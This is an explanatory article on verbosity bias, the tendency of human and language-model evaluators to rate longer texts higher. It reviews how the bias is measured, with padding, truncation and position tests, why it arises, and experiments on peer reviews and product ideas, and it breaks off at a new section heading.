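# Verbosity bias: how the length of a text affects its perceived quality and its influence

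## What verbosity bias is and how it is measured

Verbosity bias is the tendency of an evaluator, human or machine, to rate a text higher because it is longer, even though the extra words add nothing of value. It can arise wherever someone scores texts or picks the better of two, such as when teachers grade essays or conference organisers rate referees' reports. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have also given much of this work to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM used in this way is called an LLM judge.

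Researchers use language models to judge texts mostly because they are cheaper than human raters. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, paid about five cents for each verdict from OpenAI's GPT-4, against an estimated 75 cents for three minutes of a person's time. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

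An evaluator can score each text separately or make a pairwise comparison, judging which of two texts is better, sometimes with a tie allowed. Pairwise comparison picks up small differences that separate scores miss, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared. A system's win rate is the share of its pairwise comparisons that it wins. Public leaderboards rank chatbots by win rate, and some apply length control, a statistical correction that estimates what the result would be if the compared texts were equally long. Developers also use preference judgments to train a reward model, whose scores for answers guide the training of a language model.

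Decisions about people can depend on such ratings too. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 30 research funders, more than 60% of which routinely rated the quality of every referee report. Some funders discard the reports they rate low. Public consultations, complaints offices and courts also receive texts from many people. A contribution is a text that one participant submits to a shared process of this kind. Aggregation is any procedure that turns many contributions or judgments into one result, such as a summary, a vote or a ranking. Crowding out occurs when short contributions lose attention or weight because long ones enter the same process.

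### Padding and useful detail

Many papers, including *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), use "length bias" and "verbosity bias" interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish length preference from verbosity bias. Length preference is any tendency to choose the longer text, whether or not the extra words make it better. Verbosity bias is the length preference that remains when the extra words add nothing of value. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg until the yolk is firm and receives three answers.

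| Version | Answer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | About ten minutes in boiling water. | 6 |
| Padded | That is a good question, and one that many cooks ask. When boiling an egg until the yolk is firm, it is important to get the time right. The time to aim for is about ten minutes in boiling water. In short, ten minutes of boiling should do it. | 49 |
| Detailed | About ten minutes in boiling water. Allow longer in the mountains, where water boils at a lower temperature. Move the egg to cold water afterwards: otherwise it goes on cooking in its own heat, and a grey-green ring can form around the yolk. | 43 |

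The padded answer gives the same advice as the concise one. Its other 43 words are padding, meaning words that add no information or argument. An evaluator who ranks it above the concise answer because it is longer shows verbosity bias. Ranking the detailed answer above the concise one is a length preference but not a bias, because a cook at high altitude who follows the six-word answer ends up with a soft yolk.

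Nobody can test for verbosity bias by checking whether long and short texts win equally often, because length may properly count in judging an answer. Saito and colleagues contrast length with gender and race, which should play no part in a fair decision.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of length from that of information. They had GPT-4 write ordinary, concise and detailed answers to the same instructions, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the detailed answers to the ordinary ones and the ordinary ones to the concise ones. But when they pasted three copies of an ordinary answer together, its win rate against the single copy fell below 50%. They conclude that length affects the judge's verdict mainly through the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy (roughly, how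 unpredictable the answer is to someone who knows the question). This measures only the quantity of information, so a surprising fact that the reader has no use for raises it as much as a useful one.

Usefulness depends on what the reader asked for. If the cook had written "just give me the number", the remark about mountains would be unnecessary. *BiasScope* (2026), which presents an automated search for biases in LLM judges, lists several separate tendencies: a preference for length regardless of quality, a preference for comprehensive answers beyond what is strictly needed, and a susceptibility to irrelevant information. Anyone building a test has to decide first what counts as adding nothing, and much of the disagreement about the size of the bias comes from that decision.

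### Correlation between length and verdict

The easiest way to measure verbosity bias is to take comparisons that evaluators have already made, note the difference in length within each pair, and count how often the longer text won. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which examines how far people and LLM judges agree on multilingual material, plots the longer answer's share of wins against the difference in words. For the LLM judges, this share was around 0.6 when the gap was 40 to 100 words, whereas 0.5 would mean no preference. Saito and colleagues generated 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, had GPT-4 compare pairs of them, and found that it almost always chose the longer answer once the gap was large enough.

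Saito and colleagues add that this does not establish verbosity bias, since the longer answers may simply have been better. In real texts, longer ones often are. *On the peer review reports* (2023) presents a preliminary finding that papers with longer referee reports tended to be cited more later. Goldberg and colleagues raise the same difficulty about a survey at a 2012 computer-vision conference, where authors rated longer reviews as slightly more helpful. The data fit both explanations, that the longer reviews were better and that their length created an illusion of quality.

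Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, put the difficulty into symbols for reward models. Let *R* be the score, and let *W* be 1 for a long text and 0 for a short one. The correlation approach estimates

E[*R* | *W* = 1] − E[*R* | *W* = 0],

the average score of the long texts minus the average score of the short ones. The quantity of interest is

E[*R*(*Y*(1)) − *R*(*Y*(0))],

where *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are a long and a short version of one text, alike in every other respect. The two expressions can differ widely if the long texts in the data also happen to be more accurate, better spelled or more carefully laid out. In the reward models that they examined, the first expression gave much larger length effects than their own estimate of the second.

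Comparing a judge's choices with a reference verdict removes part of the confusion. Saito and colleagues use human preferences as the reference. They take the judge's error rate on pairs where people preferred the shorter text and subtract its error rate on pairs where people preferred the longer one. A judge that errs on half of the first group and a tenth of the second scores 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes accuracy when the longer answer is preferred and subtracts accuracy when the shorter one is preferred, which gives the same number because an error rate is one minus an accuracy.

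The measure compares the judge with human raters, who may also prefer long answers. If they do, it shows only how much the judge's preference for length exceeds theirs and misses the preference they share. A single number can also hide how the effect changes with the difference in length between answers, so Saito and colleagues advise showing the full plot beside it.

### Padding tests and the signed bias score

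In a padding test, the experimenter makes a longer version of a text with the same content and sees whether the verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues picked 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original, so that five items became ten. As a basic check, they also confirmed that the judges declared a tie between two identical answers.

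Goldberg and colleagues ran a padding test on people. They lengthened ten referee reports by hand, from a mean of 268 words to 755, by repeating the summary in other sections, turning the form's headings into introductory sentences, writing out the multiple-choice answers and copying in the paper's abstract. Each of 458 evaluators saw only one version, so none could spot the repetition by comparing the two. Because the versions were assigned at random, a systematic difference in scores must come from the lengthening.

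Measuring the bias this way depends on the assumption that padding would not change a perfect evaluator's verdict, which can fail in two ways. A perfect evaluator might well mark the longer version down because padding wastes the reader's time. It could also prefer the longer version because the added text is useful, and this failure is harder to notice. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, uses a rewriting prompt that calls for a solution two or three times as long with the same answer, but also with more explanation, more thorough steps and additional context. A student who is stuck on the problem could reasonably prefer the result, which resembles the detailed egg answer more than the padded one.

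Rewriting can also change other things. Reber and colleagues noticed that a language model corrected typing errors even when they had told it to change only the attribute under study. To correct for this, they rewrite twice. They have the model shorten a long original and then lengthen the result, and they compare these two rewrites, which have both lost the original's typing errors. The correction works if the model makes the same kinds of incidental change when shortening as when lengthening.

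*AudioJudge* (2025), which studies LLM judges of speech, avoids rewriting by using pairs of answers that differ in length but that people rated as ties. Here too, the human ratings may reflect a preference for length. If the raters slightly favoured long answers, the longer answer in a tied pair was probably the weaker one.

Once a set of pairs ought to end in ties, one number can summarise the verdicts. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, defines a signed bias score

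*b* = P(prefers longer) − P(prefers shorter).

The score *b* runs from −1, where the judge always picks the shorter text, to +1, where it always picks the longer. If a judge chooses the longer text in 30 of 50 pairs, chooses the shorter in 10 and declares a tie in the other 10, then *b* = 30/50 − 10/50 = +0.40.

Ties stay in the denominator. Without them, the longer text would have won 30 of 40 decided pairs, or 75%, which makes the preference look stronger although the verdicts are the same. A score of zero is ambiguous because it can come from 50 ties, when the judge sees no difference, or from 25 choices each way, when the judge is guessing or has reasons that happen to balance. Reports should therefore give the share of ties alongside the score. Chance also matters with only 50 pairs, and a rough 95% interval around the +0.40 in the example runs from about +0.18 to +0.62.

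### Truncation tests

A judge that scores zero on padded pairs may be immune to padding, or may be unable to tell a good text from a poor one. Soumik separates the two possibilities with a truncation test. He took 25 comprehensive answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length. The full answer is more complete than the shortened one, so a competent judge should choose it. Each kind of evaluator produces a different pattern of results across the two tests.

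| What the evaluator responds to | *b* on padded pairs | Share of truncated pairs in which it picks the complete text |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | Positive | Close to 1 |
| Quality | Zero or negative | Close to 1 |
| Neither | Zero | About 0.5 |

A high truncation score is therefore not evidence for or against verbosity bias, because a judge that simply counts words would get every pair right. All five judges in Soumik's study scored at least 0.88, including the three that also preferred padded text, so a judge can recognise completeness and still reward filler. The test is fairly easy, though, because an answer missing more than half of its content is much easier to spot than one missing a single useful paragraph. With 25 pairs, each verdict also moves the score by four percentage points.

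### Position and formatting

The order in which a judge reads two texts can affect its verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and gave the two similar answers to a judge in both orders. Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 30%. If an experimenter always put the longer text first, a position bias as strong as Claude-v1's would yield a *b* of roughly +0.75 even if length had no effect. To prevent this, experimenters usually ask twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count a win only when both verdicts agree. Randomising the order also works in a large sample. Soumik found position effects of at most 0.04 in his five more recent judges, so the problem is now smaller, at least for those models.

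Careless scoring can let position distort the results again. In Soumik's padded pairs, the longer text came first in 34 cases and second in 16, partly because some of the "expanded" answers were shorter than the originals. An earlier version of his analysis counted every choice of the first text as a choice of the longer one. A judge that always picked the longer text would therefore have scored 34/50 − 16/50 = +0.36 instead of +1. Soumik corrected the figures by matching each verdict to the text that was actually longer.

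Tests of verbosity bias also need to control for formatting, because a model that expands a plain paragraph may add headings and bullet points, and the judge may respond to those. Style bias is a preference for a text's formatting with content held fixed. To measure it, Soumik wrote the same content once as plain prose and once in Markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold type, and showed each pair in both orders. Four of the five judges leaned towards the Markdown version, with scores between +0.40 and +0.76, while GPT-4o scored +0.10. Two human annotators, on a sample of 30 pairs, chose Markdown 57% of the time. Effects of that size could easily be mistaken for verbosity bias, so both versions in a padding test should have the same layout, though this can be hard to achieve. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, for example, the padded answer has twice as many list items as the original,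 and a judge that favours lists could choose it for that reason.

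## Why longer texts can gain influence

The simplest explanation for length preference is that longer texts usually tell the reader more, so evaluators are responding to the content rather than the length. Another explanation, from research on persuasion, is that readers who do not weigh the content closely take length itself as a sign of strength or effort. Both explanations predict that a long and useful text will do well, but only the second predicts that padding will help. Longer texts can also gain influence by arithmetic alone. When many texts compete for one reader's time, longer ones take up more of it, and when several judges share a preference for length, combining their judgments does not cancel it out.

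### Information mass and desirability

Hu and colleagues turn the first explanation into a formula. Let *Q*(*z* | *x*) be the quality that an evaluator sees in an answer *z* to an instruction *x*. A system wins a comparison when its answer has a higher *Q* than the reference answer. They assume that

*Q*(*z* | *x*) ∝ *D*(*z* | *x*) + *H*(*z* | *x*).

The first term, *D*, is desirability, the probability that the evaluator accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abusive language, but not on length. The second term, *H*, is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which normally grows with length.

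Only information mass can be measured directly, as the conditional entropy of the text. To study desirability, Hu and colleagues told GPT-4 to write answers with a particular fault or virtue, kept the average entropy close to that of ordinary answers, and attributed any change in win rate to desirability. They used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. Biased, self-contradictory, illogical and toxic answers all won far less than half of their comparisons against ordinary ones, as did answers to a "verbose" prompt that asked for trivial information and tangential anecdotes. Prompts that asked for relevance or sound logic raised the win rate.

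Under the formula, padding an answer with repetition should gain nothing because it adds no information, and it may make the answer less coherent. This fits the earlier finding that an answer pasted three times lost to the single copy. The effect of trivia is harder to predict because trivia adds entropy while lowering desirability. In the experiment, the verbose answers had about as much entropy as the ordinary ones, so the result shows that digression hurts an answer but not whether a much longer digression could add enough entropy to make up for this.

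An example from Hu and colleagues suggests that a preference for more information can sometimes be verbosity bias. The instruction was to decide whether a tweet calling someone an idiot was offensive. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred a redundant answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. Hu and colleagues explain that the extra length raised the answer's information mass and inflated its perceived quality. If so, GPT-4 favored the longer answer for information that the reader had no use for.

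They also asked GPT-4 to answer the same instructions within five length ranges, and compared these answers with its ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words.

| Words requested | Mean words written | Entropy | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 364 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 414 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 435 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 447 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 456 | 67.0% |

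Entropy rises steeply at first and then slowly. Going from 146 to 355 words adds about 50 units, while going from 708 to 913 words, an almost equal increase in length, adds about 9. The win rate rises with entropy until the last row, where the win rate falls. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers lose desirability, for example by becoming less consistent.

That may be right, but the experiment doesn't measure desirability separately. Under the formula, any fall in win rate while entropy rises counts as a drop in desirability, so the formula can fit almost any result. An independent measure, such as a count of contradictions in each answer, would make the explanation easier to test.

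The explanation also depends on which model is the judge. Llama 3 70B, a large open model from Meta, gave results that matched GPT-4's. When the much smaller Llama 3 8B was the judge, answers pasted three times over won considerably more often. The copies add no information, so the smaller model must have been responding to length or to something else about the repetition.

### AdapAlpaca and matched lengths

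If a judge favours long answers for the information in them, one fair way to compare systems is to match the lengths of their answers. Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca to do this. It replaces AlpacaEval's single reference answer with five, one from each length range in the table, and compares the tested answer with the reference from its own range. A 700-word answer, for example, is compared with a reference of 600 to 800 words.

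AdapAlpaca compares each answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word length range. On AlpacaEval, a prompt that asked GPT-4 for richly detailed, relevant and logical answers raised its win rate from 50% to 70.2%. The same answers won 57.8% on AdapAlpaca, so well over half of their apparent advantage disappeared when the reference was also long. The win rate for answers to a prompt that asked only for brevity rose from 16.0% on AlpacaEval to 28.4% on AdapAlpaca. They still lost most of their comparisons, perhaps because a 30-word answer can still be compared with a 190-word one.

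The correction was smaller when Hu and colleagues applied it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and tends to make its answers longer. In the largest model they tested (70 billion parameters), DPO lengthened the average answer from 184 to 267 words. It raised the win rate by 8.3 percentage points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca. By AdapAlpaca's measure, then, most of the improvement was not due to length.

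To check the method against human judgment, 25 researchers and professionals from the technology industry compared the same answers. The win rates from people and from GPT-4 differed by small amounts, about one percentage point on the matched pairs and three to five points on the unmatched pairs. People were harsher on brevity, with concise answers winning 10.8% of their comparisons and 16.0% of GPT-4's. Here too, agreement between people and GPT-4 cannot rule out a bias that they share.

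Matching also removes the advantage of length even when the extra words are useful. In the egg example, the 43-word answer with the warning about altitude would be compared with a reference of similar length and get no credit for telling the cook more than the six-word answer did. AdapAlpaca thus measures how well a system uses a given length, but not whether it chose a suitable length. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stretching or cutting a reference answer to fit a length range can change its quality.

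### Length as a cue

A reader may prefer a long text without taking in what it contains. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, readers compare the arguments with what they already know and judge their merits, which takes both motivation and ability. When either is low, readers may take the peripheral route and rely on a cue, a feature of the situation that suggests a conclusion without their having to study the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo compare this with a student who has not prepared for a multiple-choice test and tries "b" because he has already marked "c" twice.

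In the model, the less closely people examine the arguments, the more the cues influence them. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to buy a brand. Teenagers who do not smoke have little motivation to study the list, but they may briefly think better of the brand because there seem to be so many arguments for it. Slides on the model, published by the National Cancer Institute (2020), describe the shortcut more generally: people who think little about a message may simply count the items of information in it.

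Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, suggest that people may learn to treat length as a sign of strength if the strong messages they have encountered tended to be longer and more detailed than the weak ones. This rule depends on the same correlation between length and information that the first explanation describes. It works as long as writers lengthen their texts only when they have more to say, so padding can mislead readers who rely on it. Length could also suggest effort, because a 2,000-word letter used to take its writer several hours. That inference is weaker when a language model can produce the letter in a minute.

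#### Experiments with more arguments

The best-known early experiments show that people use shortcuts, but they provide less evidence about length than one might expect. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, analysed the responses of 183 students who read an interview with a university administrator. The administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should divide its year into trimesters. He gave either six arguments or two, and he made himself likable by praising undergraduates or unlikable by insulting them. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, while others expected to discuss a different one.

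Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more after reading six arguments, and the administrator's likability made no difference to them. The other students moved more towards the position of a likable administrator, and the number of arguments had no significant effect on them. The less involved students therefore did not use length as a cue. The six-argument message did contain more arguments, and it had its clearest effect on the students with the most reason to read closely, as the information account would predict.

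Even this contrast is weaker than the summary suggests. The less involved students also favoured the longer message, about half as strongly as the others, and a direct test found no significant difference between the groups in the effect of the number of arguments (*p* = 0.24).

In a second experiment, Chaiken had 80 students in Toronto read either five arguments for trimesters from an unlikable speaker or one argument from a likable speaker. Students who believed that any change was years away moved 4.7 points on a 15-point scale after the single argument and 2.2 points after the five. When the change seemed close, the five arguments moved students slightly more, but the difference was not significant. A reader who relies on cues may thus favour the shorter text if a stronger cue accompanies it. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and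 Goldman (1981) similarly found that the quality of arguments counted when the issue mattered to the reader, and the expertise of the source counted when it did not.

An experiment that Petty and Cacioppo published in 1984 more directly supports the idea that people use quantity as a cue. According to Wood and colleagues, people who seemed to be following simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. But *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) compared the same two numbers and found no significant overall effect on any measure. Some students in that study had higher stakes because they could vote on their own examination questions, but this had no significant overall effect either. Nine arguments normally contain more information than three, so these studies cannot show how readers respond to padding.

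#### An experiment close to padding

Wood and colleagues came closer by keeping the arguments the same. They asked 120 psychology students to spend two minutes listing their beliefs about preserving the environment and two minutes listing what they had done about it. They divided the students into three groups by the number of items listed, which they used as a measure of how much knowledge came readily to mind. One or two weeks later, the students read an interview with a biology student who was not strongly in favour of preservation and gave three arguments for his view.

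Each argument, strong or weak, had a long version averaging about 160 words and a short one averaging between 70 and 85. The long versions were wordier and somewhat more detailed, but Wood and colleagues describe the information as essentially the same. Students in a pretest rated the two versions as similarly strong and easy to understand.

Among the students with the least knowledge, the longer interview shifted opinions significantly more, by about 1.5 points on a 15-point scale. These students were swayed no more by strong arguments than by weak ones. In the other two groups, length had no significant effect, and the best-informed students were swayed more by strong arguments. General diligence does not seem to explain the pattern, because how much students could say about a different topic, psychological research, did not predict their change of opinion.

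These results match the cue account, with two reservations. The test of whether length mattered more to some groups than to others was not significant (*p* < 0.17), so the difference between groups is less certain than the effect within the least-informed group. The long versions also added a little detail, so they were not pure padding.

The students also rated the message for strength, care, persuasiveness and fairness. Length had no significant effect on the combined score, even in the group whose opinions it shifted, so a text can gain influence through length without being rated as better. The students did judge the speaker to be more expert when his message was long (*p* = 0.05). In the group averages, almost all of this difference came from the better-informed students, which is unexpected under the cue account, but the statistical tests did not confirm a difference between groups.

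The two explanations lead to different expectations about what a writer can gain by adding words.

| What the writer adds | Evaluator responds to information | Evaluator uses length as a cue |
|---|---|---|
| The same points again | No gain, and perhaps a loss of coherence | Gain |
| Trivia off the topic | Gain or loss, depending on how much the digression annoys | Gain |
| Useful detail | Gain | Gain, even if nobody takes the detail in |

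The last column applies to readers who lack the time, interest or knowledge to examine the text. Readers who do examine it should give padding no credit. An official with hundreds of submissions on an unfamiliar subject is closer to the first group, and a specialist with one report is closer to the second. Opinions based on cues may also fade. In Chaiken's follow-up calls about ten days later, students who had not expected to discuss the topic had lost over a third of the opinion change that the likable speaker produced. Such fading makes little difference when the reader scores the text or makes a decision the same day.

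### Word shares and reading time

Longer texts can crowd out shorter ones even if every reader judges every text perfectly. In a hypothetical public consultation, 900 people write 100 words each and 100 people write 2,000 words each. The long comments contain 200,000 of the 290,000 words, so a tenth of the people supply 69% of the text.

More generally, if a share *p* of the participants write *k* times as much as everyone else, their share of the words is

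*pk* / (1 − *p* + *pk*).

With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 20, this is 2 / 2.9, or 0.69. With *k* = 9, the same tenth would supply half of the words.

If one official reads for ten hours at 240 words a minute, they will cover 144,000 words, about half of the total. If the comments arrive in random order and the official reads each one in full, about 450 of the 900 short comments will go unread. Had everyone written 100 words, the official would have read all 1,000 comments in just under seven hours, so the short comments go unread because other people wrote long ones.

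If the official reads the comments in random order, about half of the long ones go unread too. The official sees roughly 450 short comments and 50 long ones, so long comments still make up a tenth of those read. Counting each person once in this sample gives a good estimate of the proportion of respondents who favour a proposal. The sample is more likely to miss information that few people have. If only one respondent knows that a planned road crosses a flood channel, and says so in 100 words, there is an even chance that the official never reads it. If five people mention the channel independently, the chance that all five comments go unread is about 3%.

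The result depends heavily on how the official reads.

| Reading rule | Short comments read, of 900 | Long comments read, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, each in full | About 450 | About 50 |
| Shortest first, each in full | 900 | 27 |
| Longest first, each in full | 0 | 72 |
| No more than two minutes on each | 900 | 100, but only the first 480 words |

If the official reads the shortest comments first, he or she will get through all the short ones but miss most of the long ones. Starting with the longest, perhaps because they look more serious, would leave no time for the short ones. With a limit of two minutes per comment, the official opens every comment and finishes in about nine and a half hours, but reads only a quarter of each long one. Skimming would have a similar effect, and would do little harm if writers put their main points at the start or if most of the rest were padding.

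A second official would remove the problem, since the two could read nearly everything in ten hours. It may also be wrong to assume a constant reading speed, because people can probably get through repeated material faster than new material. A language model asked to summarise all the comments has no ten-hour limit, but it would take experiments to find out whether its summary favours the people who wrote most of the words.

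Whether the long comments have too much influence depends on their content as well as their share of the words. If each long comment contained twenty times as much useful information as a short one, the official would be right to spend twenty times as long on it. If each had only 100 words of substance, the 200,000 words would include 190,000 words of padding, which alone would take the official over 13 hours to read.

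Giving each person equal weight prevents their share of the words from directly determining their influence. If the official reads everything and records one position for each respondent, the people who wrote the long comments have 10% of the weight. An official who counts arguments or pages instead may give them far more. But recording only positions gives no extra weight to a comment with better evidence.

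### Pooling judges who share a bias

Organisations often ask several people or models to judge the same texts, expecting individual mistakes to cancel out. This works if mistakes are as likely to go one way as the other. If the judges share a preference for longer texts, combining their judgments does not remove it, and a vote can even strengthen it.

Consider, again as an illustration, a short text and a padded version of equal merit. An unbiased judge who has to choose would pick each with probability 0.5. Suppose instead that each of nine independent judges picks the padded version with probability 0.6. The padded version wins the vote if at least five of them pick it, and the probability of this is

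Σ C(9, *j*) × 0.6^*j* × 0.4^(9−*j*), summed over *j* = 5, …, 9,

where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways of choosing *j* judges out of nine. The sum is 0.73. With 25 such judges it would be about 0.85, and with 101 about 0.98. Adding judges makes the result more reliable, in the sense that another panel would probably reach the same verdict, but the verdict follows the bias.

Averaging scores instead of counting votes does not remove a bias that the judges share. If each judge's score for the padded text, minus the score for the short one, equals a common bias *b* plus an independent random error with standard deviation *σ*, the average over *n* judges still includes all of *b*, while the standard deviation of the error shrinks to *σ*/√*n*. If the errors are normally distributed and a single judge favours the padded text with probability 0.6, the padded text has the higher average score among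 nine judges with probability 0.78.

The calculations assume that the judges make mistakes independently. Nine copies of the same language model may make nearly the same mistakes. If they do, the vote adds little, the probability stays closer to 0.6, and the panel is about as biased as a single judge.

They also assume that the probability is 0.6 for every pair of texts, but a judge can average 0.6 even if the probability varies between pairs. Suppose that all nine judges always choose the padded text in the fifth of pairs where the padding is most impressive, and choose at random in the rest. Each judge still picks the padded text 60% of the time (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5), but now the majority does too. A judge's average over many pairs is therefore not enough to predict how often a panel's majority will pick the padded text.

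Mixing judges with opposite leanings can work much better than adding more of the same kind. If five judges each choose the padded text with probability 0.6 and four others each choose it with probability 0.4, the majority chooses it with probability 0.53. Allowing ties helps if judges use them when the texts are equally good.

The assumption that the two texts are equally good also matters. If padding puts judges off so much that each chooses the shorter text with probability 0.6, a majority of nine independent judges will choose it with probability 0.73. Majority voting amplifies whichever preference the judges already have, so a panel helps against padding only if its typical member already tends to prefer the shorter text.

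## Experiments with human evaluators

At NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, Goldberg and colleagues ran the clearest test so far of whether people rate padded text higher. Experiments on product ideas, chatbot answers and legal documents are harder to interpret, mainly because their longer texts often contained more than padding.

### The peer-review trial

Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reports, each on a different paper. Where one referee had written "Training efficiency", the padded version has "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency." They published two of the padded reports, and both end with a long paragraph that repeats the main points.

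The 458 evaluators were 334 reviewers and 124 meta-reviewers, who each oversee the reviewing of many papers. None had handled the paper they were given, so none had seen the original review. They received the paper along with the review, and they knew only that the researchers wanted to learn how people evaluate reviews. They could rarely have found the original online, because the conference rejected eight of the ten papers and the reviews of those eight are not public.

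The evaluators scored each report from 1 to 7, where 3 meant fair, 4 good and 5 very good. The original reports averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29, a gain of 0.56 points. Goldberg and colleagues also paired every score for a padded report with every score for its original, which gave over 500 pairs per paper. Their statistic τ is the share of pairs in which the padded report scored higher, with a tie counting as half. It was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.69.

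If one evaluator reads the original and another reads the padded version, the second evaluator gives the higher score about 64% of the time, with ties broken at random. If length had no effect, this would be 50%. The equivalent signed bias score is 2τ − 1 = +0.28, although here no evaluator compared the two versions side by side.

| Score | τ | 95% interval | Gain in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
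| Overall quality (7-point scale) | 0.64 | 0.60–0.69 | 0.56 |
| Overall quality, reviewers only | 0.65 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.58 |
| Overall quality, meta-reviewers only | 0.61 | 0.52–0.71 | 0.39 |
| Coverage (5-point scale) | 0.71 | 0.66–0.76 | 0.83 |
| Constructiveness (5-point scale) | 0.60 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.37 |
| Substantiation (5-point scale) | 0.59 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.31 |
| Understanding of the paper (5-point scale) | 0.57 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.25 |

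Padding raised the scores given by meta-reviewers less than those given by reviewers, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. The trial therefore provides little evidence that seniority reduces the bias.

In the same study, Goldberg and colleagues fitted a statistical model to thousands of other evaluations from the conference to separate a report's underlying quality from its evaluator's leniency and from chance. In that model, underlying quality has a variance of 0.581, or a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, so padding raised a report's score by nearly three quarters of a standard deviation. If quality follows a normal distribution, as the model assumes, that would lift an average report above roughly 77% of the others. Authors' bias towards favourable reviews of their own papers was larger, at 1.41 points.

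### Could the higher coverage scores be right?

Coverage rose most, by 0.83 points on a scale spanning four points. The padding repeated what was already there, so this looks like a mistake by the evaluators, but the questionnaire makes that less clear. It defined coverage as commenting adequately on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and on its strengths and weaknesses. One of the original reports has only tick-box ratings for the first three ("Soundness: 3 good"). Its padded version adds a sentence saying that all three are good. An evaluator who took the definition literally could argue that only the padded report comments on them.

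The argument is weak, because authors learn no more from a sentence calling the presentation good than from a ticked box, and the questionnaire specified adequate comments. Still, some of the rise in coverage may be due to how evaluators interpreted the question rather than how they perceived the report. Padding the text without including the ratings would have avoided this doubt.

The padding may also have made some reports easier to follow. In one published example, the longer version splits a dense paragraph of criticism into four shorter ones and announces each step of the argument. These changes could help a reader even though they add no information.

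These two points explain the higher scores on the other criteria less well. Substantiation required arguments grounded in the paper, and constructiveness required suggestions the authors could act on. The padding added neither, but both scores rose. Evaluators may have formed a better general impression of the longer report, which then influenced their answers to every question. This would also explain part of the rise in coverage.

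### Padded product ideas

Non-academics show the bias too. In *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, Kornish and Jones (2021) studied how people rate short descriptions of possible new products, which companies often collect by the hundred from the public. Across nine sets of ideas, longer descriptions received higher creativity ratings, with an average correlation of 0.34. Length correlated more weakly with people's intention to buy the product, at 0.14.

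To find out whether length caused the higher ratings, the researchers took 29 ideas from students and wrote two longer versions of each. One repeated the original and added only obvious remarks. For example, it said that a proposed large plastic storage box with shelves "will be made of plastic so it is durable". The other version added concrete but unsurprising details, such as a handle. About 150 online workers each rated all 29 ideas, seeing one version of each.

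| Change from the original description | Creativity | Difference from products on the market | Intention to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | +0.10 (*p* = 0.04) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.12) | 0.00 |
| Added detail | +0.17 (*p* = 0.01) | +0.15 (*p* = 0.02) | 0.00 |

Padding raised creativity ratings by more than half as much as real detail did, and ratings of the two longer versions did not differ significantly. The effect was small and only just reached significance. Neither padding nor real detail made people more interested in buying the product.

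In a second experiment, Kornish and Jones varied the length more. The long versions were two to nearly five times as long as the originals, and the shortest were stubs of around 30 characters. Creativity averaged 2.70 for the stubs, 3.30 for the originals and 3.47 for the long versions, and this time the long versions also raised the intention to buy, by 0.14. But the long versions added examples of use and extra options as well as repetition, so the increase may come from the content, and the padding-only comparison remains the better test of verbosity bias.

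Kornish and Jones expected these ratings to come from people who were hardly paying attention and used length as a cue, but their data did not support this. They found more support for the explanation that a longer description seems more complex, partly because it takes more effort to read, and that people take complexity as a sign of novelty. If this explanation is right, the bias should be stronger for qualities connected with novelty than for a reader's own wish to have the product, which is roughly what they observed.

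In the experiment by Wood and colleagues, longer arguments shifted the opinions of the least-informed students without raising their ratings of the message. By contrast, padding the product ideas raised their ratings but not the intention to buy. An experiment that measures only one kind of response can therefore miss an effect or exaggerate its practical importance.

### Confidence in a chatbot's answers

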